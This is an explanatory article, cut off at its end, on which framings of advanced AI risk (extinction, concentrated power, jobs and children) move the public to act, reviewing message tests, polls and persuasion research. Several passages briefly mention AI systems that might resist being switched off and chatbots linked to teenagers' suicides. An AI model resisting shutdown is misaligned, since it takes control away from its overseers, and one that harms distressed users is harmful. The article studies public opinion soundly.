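# Which framings of advanced AI risk move the public to action

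## What a frame is, and how its effect on action is measured

People who want the public to act on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how to describe those risks. Some warn of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains, and of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Others talk about lost jobs and chatbots that harm children. A third group talks about the companies and billionaires who stand to gain power from AI. The three groups may want the same law, but they disagree about which description will get people to sign a petition, call a legislator or change their vote. Pollsters, academics and advocacy groups have run experiments, message tests and campaigns to find out.

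A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. A full frame includes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though many messages state only one or two of these.

Framing covers two techniques. In equivalence framing, the speaker states the same fact in different words. For example, an expert can describe a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe as a 95% chance of avoiding one. The two statements are logically identical, so any difference in listeners' reactions comes from the wording alone. In emphasis framing, the speaker talks about different topics, such as jobs with one audience and extinction with another. Nearly all disputes over AI messages concern emphasis framing. Experiments that give the same technology different names are closer to equivalence framing, although a new name can bring new associations.

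A simple model from political psychology explains how emphasis could change an opinion without changing a single belief. Suppose a person's attitude is a weighted sum of separate considerations:

attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Each v is how good or bad the person thinks AI is on one consideration, and each w is how much that consideration counts when they answer. Someone might rate AI +3 for medicine, −2 for jobs and −4 for the chance of losing control of it. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is +0.1, or roughly neutral. A message about losing control might shift the weights to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which lowers the total to −1.5. The person's overall view of AI is then negative, although they have learned nothing new.

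Real messages rarely change emphasis alone. Someone who has never heard that an AI system might resist being switched off learns something from a warning about it, so the warning changes their evaluation (v) as well as the weight they give it (w). Most experiments on AI frames mix emphasis with information in this way, which affects how long their effects should last.

A US experiment from May 2024 illustrates both emphasis framing and this mixture. Researchers surveyed 3,165 people from an online panel matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race, and gave everyone a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then went straight to the questions. Another first read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits: more accurate diagnosis, more efficient work, facial recognition for public safety and personalised teaching. The third group first read a 405-word version on possible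 harms in the same areas, such as pupils no longer learning to write and spending more time with devices than with teachers.

On a seven-point scale, the risk article lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points relative to the group that read no article, while the benefits article raised it by 0.24. The risk article's other effects were smaller. It raised the importance people attached to federal regulation by 0.21 points, and their agreement that scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI applications by 0.31. The benefits article had no statistically detectable effect on either answer.

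The experiment has limits common in this field. The articles combined health, jobs, policing and schooling, so the results can't show which topic produced the effect. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but did not apply a similar filter to the group without one. This left unusually attentive readers in the two article groups, so the measured effects are probably larger than a real article would have on people scrolling past it. An earlier experiment that used single sentences instead of articles moved opinion far less. Support for developing AI was 58% with no frame, 59% after a hopeful sentence and 55% after a sentence warning of dangers up to the end of humanity.

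Three frames dominate the debate over AI risk. A capability frame is about what the technology will be able to do: "Companies are building AI that could outsmart all of us and escape our control." A power frame is about who controls AI and gains from it: "A few billionaires are using AI to take more money and more power from everyone else." A present-harm frame is about harms people can already see or expect soon: "AI is taking people's jobs and hurting their children." Campaigners also combine frames, as in a warning that billionaires are racing to build machines nobody can control. An experiment that compares frames therefore has to use only one in each text and match the texts on length, tone and speaker. Otherwise, differences in how people respond could be due to the writing rather than the frame.

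### From worry to a vote

Researchers and campaigners mean different things when they report that a message "works". The response that takes the least effort is telling an interviewer that AI is a worry. Supporting a policy takes hardly more effort, though the person has to accept that somebody should do something. The next level is stated intention, such as saying that one would sign a petition or write to a representative. A click or a signature takes seconds, and is the first of these outcomes that researchers can observe directly. Making a telephone call or spending an afternoon at a protest takes more time and some nerve.

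A vote comes last, even though choosing a different candidate takes no extra time for someone who was already going to the polls. Each person's one vote has to cover every issue, so to base it on AI they must put AI ahead of taxes, abortion, immigration and party loyalty.

An effect on one of these outcomes is weak evidence for an effect on the next. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. So a message that raises worry by ten points may add no callers. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies and found that the vast majority of questions in AI opinion surveys were about what people think, rather than what they feel or do.

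Worry about AI is also already common, so a message has less room to increase it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. The poll surveyed 2,140 American adults online or through interviewers between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The Associated Press's story, published by Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), gives 27% for "about right" and 8% for "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

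Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, so the figure was not a brief spike that autumn. The other responses show how the answer options can affect a poll's results. Pew recorded a "not sure" answer, which 16% gave, and only 19% chose "about the right pace", well below the share in the later poll. In polls without a "not sure" option, some of the people who seem content with the pace may have no opinion.

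These polls do not measure salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues. A person can be very worried about AI and still rank it fifteenth. Rating questions do not show this ranking, because respondents can call every issue very important. AP-NORC asked about priorities within the government's approach to AI, so even its 80% figures do not show whether anyone considers AI more important than grocery prices. Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem without prompting, to rank issues, or to choose between two candidates who differ on AI and on something else.

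People can also worry about AI while feeling that they can do nothing about it. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press, in a story Fortune carried, that his first concern was lost jobs, including his own. He also mentioned the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. He said of his own influence, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He already accepts the present-harm frame and half of the capability frame. More of either is unlikely to make him act unless the message also gives him something to do that he thinks would make a difference.

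### What each kind of test can show

Four designs supply most of the evidence on AI messages, and they answer different questions.

| Design | What researchers compare | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | Answers from randomly assigned groups that read different texts | Whether a text caused a change in answers, and how large a change | Whether the change lasts or appears outside the survey |
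| MaxDiff | How often people pick each message as most or least compelling from small sets | Which messages people prefer among those on the list | Whether any message on the list changes a mind |
| Before-and-after survey | Answers before and after an event or a campaign | Whether opinion moved in the real world over that period | What moved it |
| Dial test | Second-by-second dial readings from a small group | Which line of a script gains or loses the audience | Whether the reaction outlasts the session, or the wider public shares it |

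Only the survey experiment supports a claim about cause. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and every other trait, measured or not, so a difference in their answers larger than chance must come from the texts. To show whether a message works better than no message, the experiment also needs a group that reads nothing or reads about something unrelated. Without that group, it can show that a jobs message does better than an extinction message, but it can't rule out that both have little effect or make people less likely to act.

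A MaxDiff test scores messages by asking respondents to choose repeatedly among those on a list, so one message will rank first even if all of them are weak. Respondents are also judging which messages are persuasive, which doesn't show whether the messages persuaded them. They may pick the message that sounds most reasonable or the one they already agree with. The method is cheap and sorts a long list quickly, so campaigns sensibly use it to decide which messages to test in an experiment.

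Dial tests and focus groups can similarly expose a phrase that confuses people or makes them laugh at the wrong moment, which a table of averages cannot do. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, accept that such tools provide insights but doubt that they reliably uncover the causal effects of competing strategies.

Of the four methods, the before-and-after survey provides the weakest evidence of cause, but it is sometimes the only one available. Researchers can't randomly assign a country to experience an AI accident, for example. A pollster can measure a rise in worry in the weeks after one, but an election, a film or a round of layoffs in the same weeks could also have caused it. Re-interviewing the same people rules out a change in who answered, but not these other events.

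All four designs share a problem, which is that participants read a message most people would never see outside the study. Barabas and Jerit, in *Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments*, examined this problem by running a survey experiment on facts about Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, while the news was covering them. Respondents in the experiment learned the facts, but most of the public did not. Only people whose chosen news source had carried the facts, and people who had been uncertain about them from the start, learned a comparable amount.

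### How many people a test needs

Many disagreements about AI frames concern differences of two or three percentage points, and the typical survey has too few respondents to detect them.

Suppose 45% of people who read a standard message are willing to sign a petition, and a new frame raises this to 48%. Researchers conventionally want two protections. If the frame does nothing, they want no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference; if the frame does produce the three points, they want at least an 80% chance, called 80% power, of detecting it. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

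n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.48, the bracket comes to 0.4971 and the squared difference to 0.0009. The answer is roughly 4,300 people per group, or more than 8,600 for one comparison of two messages.

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference being measured. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points instead of three takes about 17,000 people per group, and detecting a single point takes about 39,000. Showing that a frame works three points better on Republicans than on Democrats takes about 35,000 people in all, if the two parties are equally represented. That is about four times the total needed to detect a three-point effect overall.

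If the true difference between two frames is three points, a typical study with 1,000 people per group has only about a 27% chance of detecting it, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. The study will usually report "no significant difference" between frames that do differ. An observed gap must exceed 4.4 points to be significant, so any significant result will overstate the true difference by nearly half or more. A field full of small studies will therefore produce a few large estimates and many null results, with the true effects somewhere in between.

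Testing many messages at once makes it more likely that one will appear to beat another by chance. Six frames, for example, make fifteen pairs to compare. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about one half. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, which is not quite true. Researchers can guard against false positives by naming the comparison they care about before they collect data, or by applying a stricter threshold for statistical significance.

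Asking people about the petition both before and after they read the text lets analysts remove much of the noise from fixed differences between people, so the study needs fewer respondents. But respondents may then notice what the study is about, or stick to their first answer to be consistent.

### The usual size of persuasion, and how long it lasts

Decades of research on political persuasion have found mostly small effects, so messages about AI will probably have small effects too.

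The largest body of comparable tests comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who obtained the complete archive of ad experiments that American campaigns, mainly Democratic and other left-leaning ones, ran on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. It covers 146 experiments, which tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 respondents. Because the archive includes every test, unsuccessful ones could not be left out. The average ad moved vote choice, measured immediately after viewing, by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

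The differences between ads were also small. The standard deviation of their true effects was 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points in those three contests (the first figure is as corrected in the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*). That is still about half the average effect, so choosing a good ad over a poor one could matter in a close race. But nobody could tell in advance which ads would work better. The researchers coded each ad for tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and other features that scholars and consultants believe matter, and found at best limited evidence that any of them did. The features that predicted success in 2018 did not predict it in 2020. Together, all the main theories explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the contest.

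If general rules about persuasion do not carry over from one election to the next, it will be hard to find a frame that reliably works for AI. A frame that won a test in 2024 may not win in 2026, when the audience has used AI more and heard more about it. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, also gives reason for doubt. Its 59 experiments could have shown that small average effects hid large ones for certain messages, senders or audiences, but the effects stayed small.

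Practitioners can reasonably reply that a campaign only needs to choose ads better than it would by guessing, which doesn't require proof that one ad beats another. Hewitt and colleagues simulated this decision and found that a campaign could benefit from spending more than 10% of its media budget on experiments. But a general claim that power frames beat capability frames needs stronger evidence than a choice of next week's ad, and people often cite results gathered for that kind of choice to support the general claim.

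Effects are also smaller in the field than in surveys. For the 2020 races below the presidency, the appendix to the study of campaign ads used a conversion factor of about 100, so an average effect of 1.51 points in the survey became 0.015 in the field, according to the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. That factor comes from candidate advertising and may not hold for messages about AI, but it suggests how much weaker an ad can be when voters have the television on at home than when paid respondents watch it to the end.

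Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments on campaign contact with nine of their own. In both sets, the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. They found two exceptions. Contact had an effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. It also had an effect when it took place long before election day and the effect was measured immediately, but that effect later faded.

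Getting people to do something they already favour is a separate problem, and campaigns have had slightly more success with it. Good Authority, a political science publication, summarises turnout experiments by the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green. Ordinary appeals to vote raised turnout by about 0.2 percentage points, while appeals that used at least one psychological technique, such as social pressure or gratitude, raised it by about two. The difference came from how campaigners asked, with no new argument about policy. An AI campaign that already has 64% of the country on its side of the "too fast" question may therefore gain more from improving how it asks people to act than from improving its warning.

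A message's effect also fades with time. The preprint *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people through five survey waves after they had seen either one or three messages on climate change. A week later, 32% of the effect remained among people who had seen one message, compared with 83% among those who had seen three. Repetition slowed the fading but did not persuade more people initially, and by eight weeks only 6% to 8% of people in either group remained persuaded.

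Other studies find slower decay. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, told Americans where the parties stood on five policy issues and found that about half of the influence remained three days later. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of a short partisan article or video clip could last up to a week. Two of their three experiments concerned breaking up large technology companies, a subject close to the power frame. They also concluded that testing whether the effects of repeated exposure add up would require an unrealistic number of respondents, so for now experiments mostly can't test the common campaign belief that repetition makes a message more effective.

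It is less settled why some effects last and others vanish. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) proposes that messages have fleeting effects when they only bring a consideration to mind, and longer-lasting ones when they supply new information or make a consideration newly relevant. In the weighted sum above, this means a change in v lasts longer than a change in w. If this is right, a warning that tells people something new about AI should have a longer-lasting effect than one that reminds them of a film.

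It is hard to measure how long a frame's effect lasts because people drop out of follow-up surveys. In one study reviewed in Coppock's manuscript, a frame about special interests raised support for a bill by 0.71 of a point on a seven-point scale, and ten days later the effect was 0.41. Only about half the sample had returned, and the later estimate was not statistically distinguishable from either zero or 0.71, so the effect may have vanished or persisted in full. Sample size is therefore a bigger problem for measuring how long an effect lasts than for measuring the initial effect.

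The effect of an AI campaign's message fades, so how much of it remains when people act depends on how soon they can act. Readers can sign a petition form directly beneath the message while the effect is greatest. By an election two months later, nearly all of the effect may be gone, unless something in the news or in their own lives keeps renewing it.

Most experiments also show people only one side of the argument. Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing effects were small in the more realistic studies, where frames competed. Outside the laboratory, AI frames always compete with each other and with the industry's arguments that AI will cure diseases and that slowing down would give China the lead. Many people who take an AI survey have already met several of these arguments, so the survey's text has less effect on them.

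When an issue becomes a partisan fight, frames may do little except remind people which side they are on. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey experiment conducted during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration policy. Voters responded to frames and party cues by falling back on their existing partisan attachments, whichever side the frames supported. AI was not yet that partisan in the United States by the autumn of 2026. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, although Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 points on whether AI was moving too fast. As long as most people have no party line on AI to fall back on, a frame can probably change more minds than it could in the Swiss referendum. Experiments from this period may therefore overstate the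 effect the same words could have once the parties have taken sides.

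## Eighteen messages ranked: jobs, children and extinction

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations tested whether Americans find warnings about extinction more or less compelling than warnings about familiar concerns such as jobs and children. Seismic is a non-profit that uses media and data to draw attention to AI's risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the results and advises campaigners who want public pressure for AI regulation not to lead with extinction.

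The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people across the United States online on October 20 and 21. Five panel providers supplied the respondents, and the researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

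Jobs came first and existential risk came last.

| Theme | Score across all respondents | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | Especially strong at ages 65 and over |
| Children | High, with little difference between the three messages | Especially strong at ages 65 and over and among women; second choice of people without children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
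| Inequality | Low | Strongest at ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low, mainly because of one message | Strongest at ages 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six at ages 18 to 24 |

The abstract overstates how consistently existential risk came last. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results some groups put another theme last, and the youngest adults put two themes below it. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, uses the same phrase.

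### How a MaxDiff score is made

The test used MaxDiff. Each of the 1,063 respondents saw 15 screens, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling message on each screen. In total, messages appeared 63,780 times, or about 3,540 times each.

The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

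Suppose respondents saw a message 3,540 times and chose it as the most compelling 1,240 times and the least compelling 620 times. Its score is (1,240 − 620) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.18. A message would score +1 if respondents chose it as the most compelling every time they saw it, −1 if they chose it as the least compelling every time, and zero if they chose it equally often as each.

On every screen, respondents choose exactly one "most" and one "least". Wins and losses therefore cancel, and if all messages appear equally often, their scores average zero. One theme can gain only if another loses. Unless all six themes tie, at least one must score below zero, even if every message would get people to make a phone call.

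Analysts often fit a statistical model to the choices instead of counting them, but the model has the same limitation. It gives each message an appeal, u, and the chance that someone picks message i as the most compelling of four is

P(i) = e^(uᵢ) ÷ (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + e^(u₃) + e^(u₄))

Adding the same amount to all four appeals multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the chances do not change. If a message's appeal follows its real effect, the choices would therefore look the same whether a jobs message raises petition signing by eight points and an extinction message raises it by five, or the jobs message raises it by one point and the extinction message lowers it by two. A campaigner would use the extinction message in the first case but should drop it in the second.

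Forced choices stop respondents from rating everything highly. Trippenbach and colleagues defend the method by arguing that it resembles real decisions, in which people have to set priorities. But someone deciding whether to call a senator is weighing the call against other plans for the afternoon, not choosing among four messages about AI.

Chance has little effect on the overall ranking. A message of average appeal, shown 3,540 times, has a margin of error of about ±0.02, or somewhat more after allowing for the weighting and for each person answering 15 times. The choice of messages creates more uncertainty, because only three sentences represent each theme. One mental health message told a very short story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Respondents disliked it enough to pull down the average for the whole theme, which was zero without it. With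 a different third message, the theme might have ranked in the middle, and three other sentences about extinction might also have done better or worse.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that the theme matters more than how a message presents it. Jobs and children outperformed the other themes in every presentation, and for both, a plain statement of the risk did better than a story or an appeal to what other people think. The mental health result counts against making this a general rule, and the researchers acknowledge that they could compare only a few messages.

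Keeping the messages the same length may also have put the extinction message at a disadvantage. Everyone knows what losing a job means, so one sentence is enough to raise that fear, but few people can work out how a computer program could kill everyone. The comparison is fair for short advertisements, but it doesn't show what a ten-minute conversation or a documentary could do.

The test also did not measure what people did afterwards, and the team's own focus groups gave reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. If that is typical, a jobs message could win a MaxDiff test but lead more people to retrain than to call Congress. Children may be the safer theme for a campaign, since the three messages about children scored consistently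 and participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots.

### What people worried about in five countries

In June 2025, before the message test, the Seismic Foundation ran a larger survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. When asked about important problems without prompting, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When asked directly about AI, 60% were concerned that it would replace human relationships and 57% that it would cost jobs. Among parents, 52% said they would worry if their child formed a friendship with an AI. The paper puts the share who would worry about a romantic relationship at 69%, while the press release for the survey report, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), puts it at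 67%.

These numbers do not explain the MaxDiff ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues also say that around 60% of people in various polls, including this survey, were concerned about losing control of AI. At least as many people worried about that as about jobs, yet jobs finished first and existential risk last. A campaign that chose its message by asking people what worries them would therefore have little reason to prefer either message.

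The survey team also looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. Respondents placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, and the analysts combined related answers into broader indices and used a clustering algorithm to sort people into 20 segments. They singled out five, and the paper concentrates on two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" worry mostly about their own jobs and finances. "World Guardians", whom the team estimates at 31.2 million people, are more affluent and slightly older, vote often and sign petitions. The team selected the five partly because their members were already more concerned about AI and more inclined to take civic action, so their readiness to act is not evidence of whether a message would move them.

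The advice to avoid messages about extinction fits World Guardians less well, because they do think about existential risk. They see AI as adding to other threats to society, and 57% worry about AI making decisions in warfare. An organisation recruiting its first few thousand volunteers might do better with a message aimed at them than with the one with the highest average score.

### Three explanations for extinction's low score

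Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why people might turn away from warnings about extinction: people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and have no personal experience to relate the danger to. The researchers describe their use of this psychology as inferential because they had no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

**Avoiding thoughts of death.** The idea comes from terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, awareness of death causes intense anxiety, which people control by holding on to their self-esteem and to a cultural worldview that gives their lives meaning. A reminder of death makes them defend both more strongly. The authors infer that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then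 make them dismiss it.

The studies they cite do not directly test that conclusion. One examined how people who had thought about death reacted to others who broke or upheld cultural values. Another was about brands, and a third was about conversations with cancer patients. A reader who becomes more attached to their worldview might reject a warning about AI, but could also become angrier at the companies threatening their way of life.

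The ranking doesn't fit well with the theory that reminders of death are enough to put people off. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, but they did better than messages about existential risk. The children theme made focus group participants think of dead teenagers, and it was among the most successful.

People who hear the extinction argument at length do not generally seem to reject it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But this audience was hardly typical, since its median estimate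 started at 50% and people who can't bear to think about death probably wouldn't attend such an event.

Wilson found a similar pattern in a pilot study with a three-minute article on superintelligence. After reading it, 52% of participants reported at least a moderate rise in concern about AI catastrophes, and 56% reported a similar rise in support for federal regulation. A pilot is weak evidence, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that existential-risk narratives also increased concern about catastrophe in randomised experiments by Hoes and Gilardi.

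People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year reaches 1,024 times its original size after ten years, but someone who assumes it grows by the same amount every year as in the first expects it to be only 11 times as large. Experiments have found this bias even in highly educated people who know about it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it leads the public to dismiss scenarios of rapid AI self-improvement as unrealistic.

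Some of the reasons people give for rejecting the extinction warning fit this account. In May 2023, AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and many said that AI was not yet a threat but might become one.

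People who answer "not yet" may underestimate exponential growth, or they may understand it well and doubt that AI is growing exponentially. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could show half the respondents how quickly a doubling quantity grows and see whether they then take the warning more seriously than the other half. The "other priorities" answers need no special psychological explanation, since a person can believe the warning and still care more about paying the rent.

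The third explanation is a **lack of personal reference**. People remember information better when they have related it to themselves (the self-reference effect), and nobody has lived through an AI takeover, whereas nearly everyone has had a job or been a teenager. This explanation fits the ranking better than the other two because the two leading themes are also the two closest to daily life.

The theory is about memory, however, so it has little bearing on a choice between four sentences that are all on the screen. The age results also fit the theory poorly. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, although most people that age have retired and their children have grown up. People without children ranked the children theme second. Respondents in both groups may have been thinking of grandchildren, nephews or neighbours. If so, a message's effect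 depends on whether people can picture harm to someone they care about, and a well-written message about catastrophe could also help them do that.

In an experiment reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, readers found AI risk stories with a single identifiable victim less vivid than stories about groups, and vividness accounted for the difference in their concern. This suggests that a campaign doesn't need one relatable victim. But the paper presents the result as consistent with earlier research that found the opposite, that people respond more to individuals than to large numbers, so it would be unwise to rely on this experiment for either view.

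Trippenbach and colleagues also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the CAIS statement appeared and otherwise stayed very low, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped after reports of individual deaths. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose with the coverage of Adam Raine's death. This shows that a named victim in the news can prompt people to look for more information. But it doesn't show whether people were responding to the theme or to the news event, because up to then reporters had real deaths to cover and no AI catastrophe.

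### Concern about extinction since 2025

The paper's premise was that years of warnings had not made the public more worried about existential risk. It reported that concern about losing control of AI was holding steady, and it found no strong evidence that concern about extinction was growing. Polls from 2026 suggest that this premise is out of date, at least for part of the American public.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, the share barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

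Other polls from September 2026 found high concern but did not measure whether it was changing. Common Dreams (2026) ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll with a similar result, which may be the same survey. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Similarly, in the 2025 ranking, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk.

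AI may also have risen among the public's concerns. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. AI was far down the list in the Seismic survey a year earlier, but that survey covered only five richer countries and used an unprompted question, so the difference may reflect the method more than a change in opinion.

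The 2026 polls weaken the claim that the public can't become more worried about extinction. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that people respond to such warnings mainly by denial. They do not overturn the MaxDiff ranking, because worry about jobs and children may have risen just as much. They also do not show that warnings caused the increase, since a lot happened in AI between the surveys.

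The gap between liberals and conservatives is a practical problem for anyone who wants to lead with extinction. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If an extinction message wins over mostly one side, it may need a different messenger to reach the other. In 2025, messages about jobs and children looked less likely to divide people, and the researchers valued the children theme as bipartisan.

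### Whether to say it plainly anyway

Some organisations have chosen to talk to the same public about extinction without softening it. The best known is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for two decades. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean it literally. They write that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduces an interview with Soares by observing that he had not moved on from the subject, while most people had turned to using AI for work, school and planning children's parties.

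ControlAI, a campaign group, takes the extinction warning to politicians. A team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Unlike the MaxDiff test, this is evidence about action, but only by politicians who had received a personal briefing. It shows that the extinction argument can persuade people in person, but does not show whether it works in printed campaign material.

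Much of the case for speaking plainly about extinction depends on which policy the speaker wants. People who hear that AI threatens jobs may ask for retraining or unemployment benefits, and people who hear that chatbots harm children may ask for age limits. None of these measures would stop a company from building a system it couldn't control. MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence, so a jobs campaign could win all its demands without achieving MIRI's goal.

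Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that campaigns on everyday harms could stall at parental controls or symbolic bans, which would satisfy the public without giving regulators any new capacity. They also warn that companies could dismiss such campaigns as moral panic. They therefore propose asking for measures that regulators could later apply to catastrophic risks as well. Public anger over chatbots and suicide could produce mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into a single environmental agenda, but they call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction.

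How far those powers would extend to catastrophic risks depends on how each law is written. A liability law could cover a catastrophe as easily as a chatbot's bad advice, as long as there were survivors to sue. A testing law would need more changes. Checking how a model talks to a distressed teenager requires different tests from checking whether it would resist being switched off, and a law written for the first purpose may not give the regulator access to the unreleased models needed for the second.

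Average scores may also be a poor guide for a movement that needs a small number of very committed people. Suppose a jobs message leaves 30% of readers mildly more sympathetic, while an extinction message leaves most unmoved but convinces one in a hundred to volunteer every weekend. The jobs message would easily win a MaxDiff test, but the extinction message might bring more people to a meeting. Trippenbach and colleagues note that early warnings of mortal danger moved people already in the AI safety community to act. They reply that this community is unusual and that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. Their own results fit terror management theory only weakly, so this reply goes beyond their evidence. It is still reasonable to doubt that a message that worked on a few thousand specialists will recruit millions of voters.

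A more practical objection is that a warning alone gives people nothing to do. A commentator in Fortune (September 2026) criticised Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher whose warning that AI could end humanity had spread well beyond people who follow technology. The commentator called the warning vague, said it named no project that anyone could shut down, and predicted that it was "more likely to create anxiety than change". This criticism applies to how Coxon made the argument, and a speaker can answer it by naming a bill or a company. It would apply equally to a warning about jobs that made no request.

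MIRI's request is specific but more drastic than the public wants. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported from a September poll that most Americans would like to slow AI development, not stop it. Campaigners who lead with extinction therefore have to persuade people both that the danger is real and that only a halt is enough.

A speaker can combine the two sides' approaches by starting with jobs and children and then moving to extinction. In focus groups in the summer of 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found that a story moving from present harms to future catastrophe appealed to both liberals and conservatives. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to make a similar link by building on early successes and presenting each everyday harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation. When they tested messages, they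 did not examine whether this works.

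## Superintelligence or concentrated power: which worries people more

A campaign can warn about advanced AI without using the word "extinction" by focusing on who will control it. In October 2025, the research and decision-making website Clearer Thinking asked the same people about both superintelligence and concentrated power.

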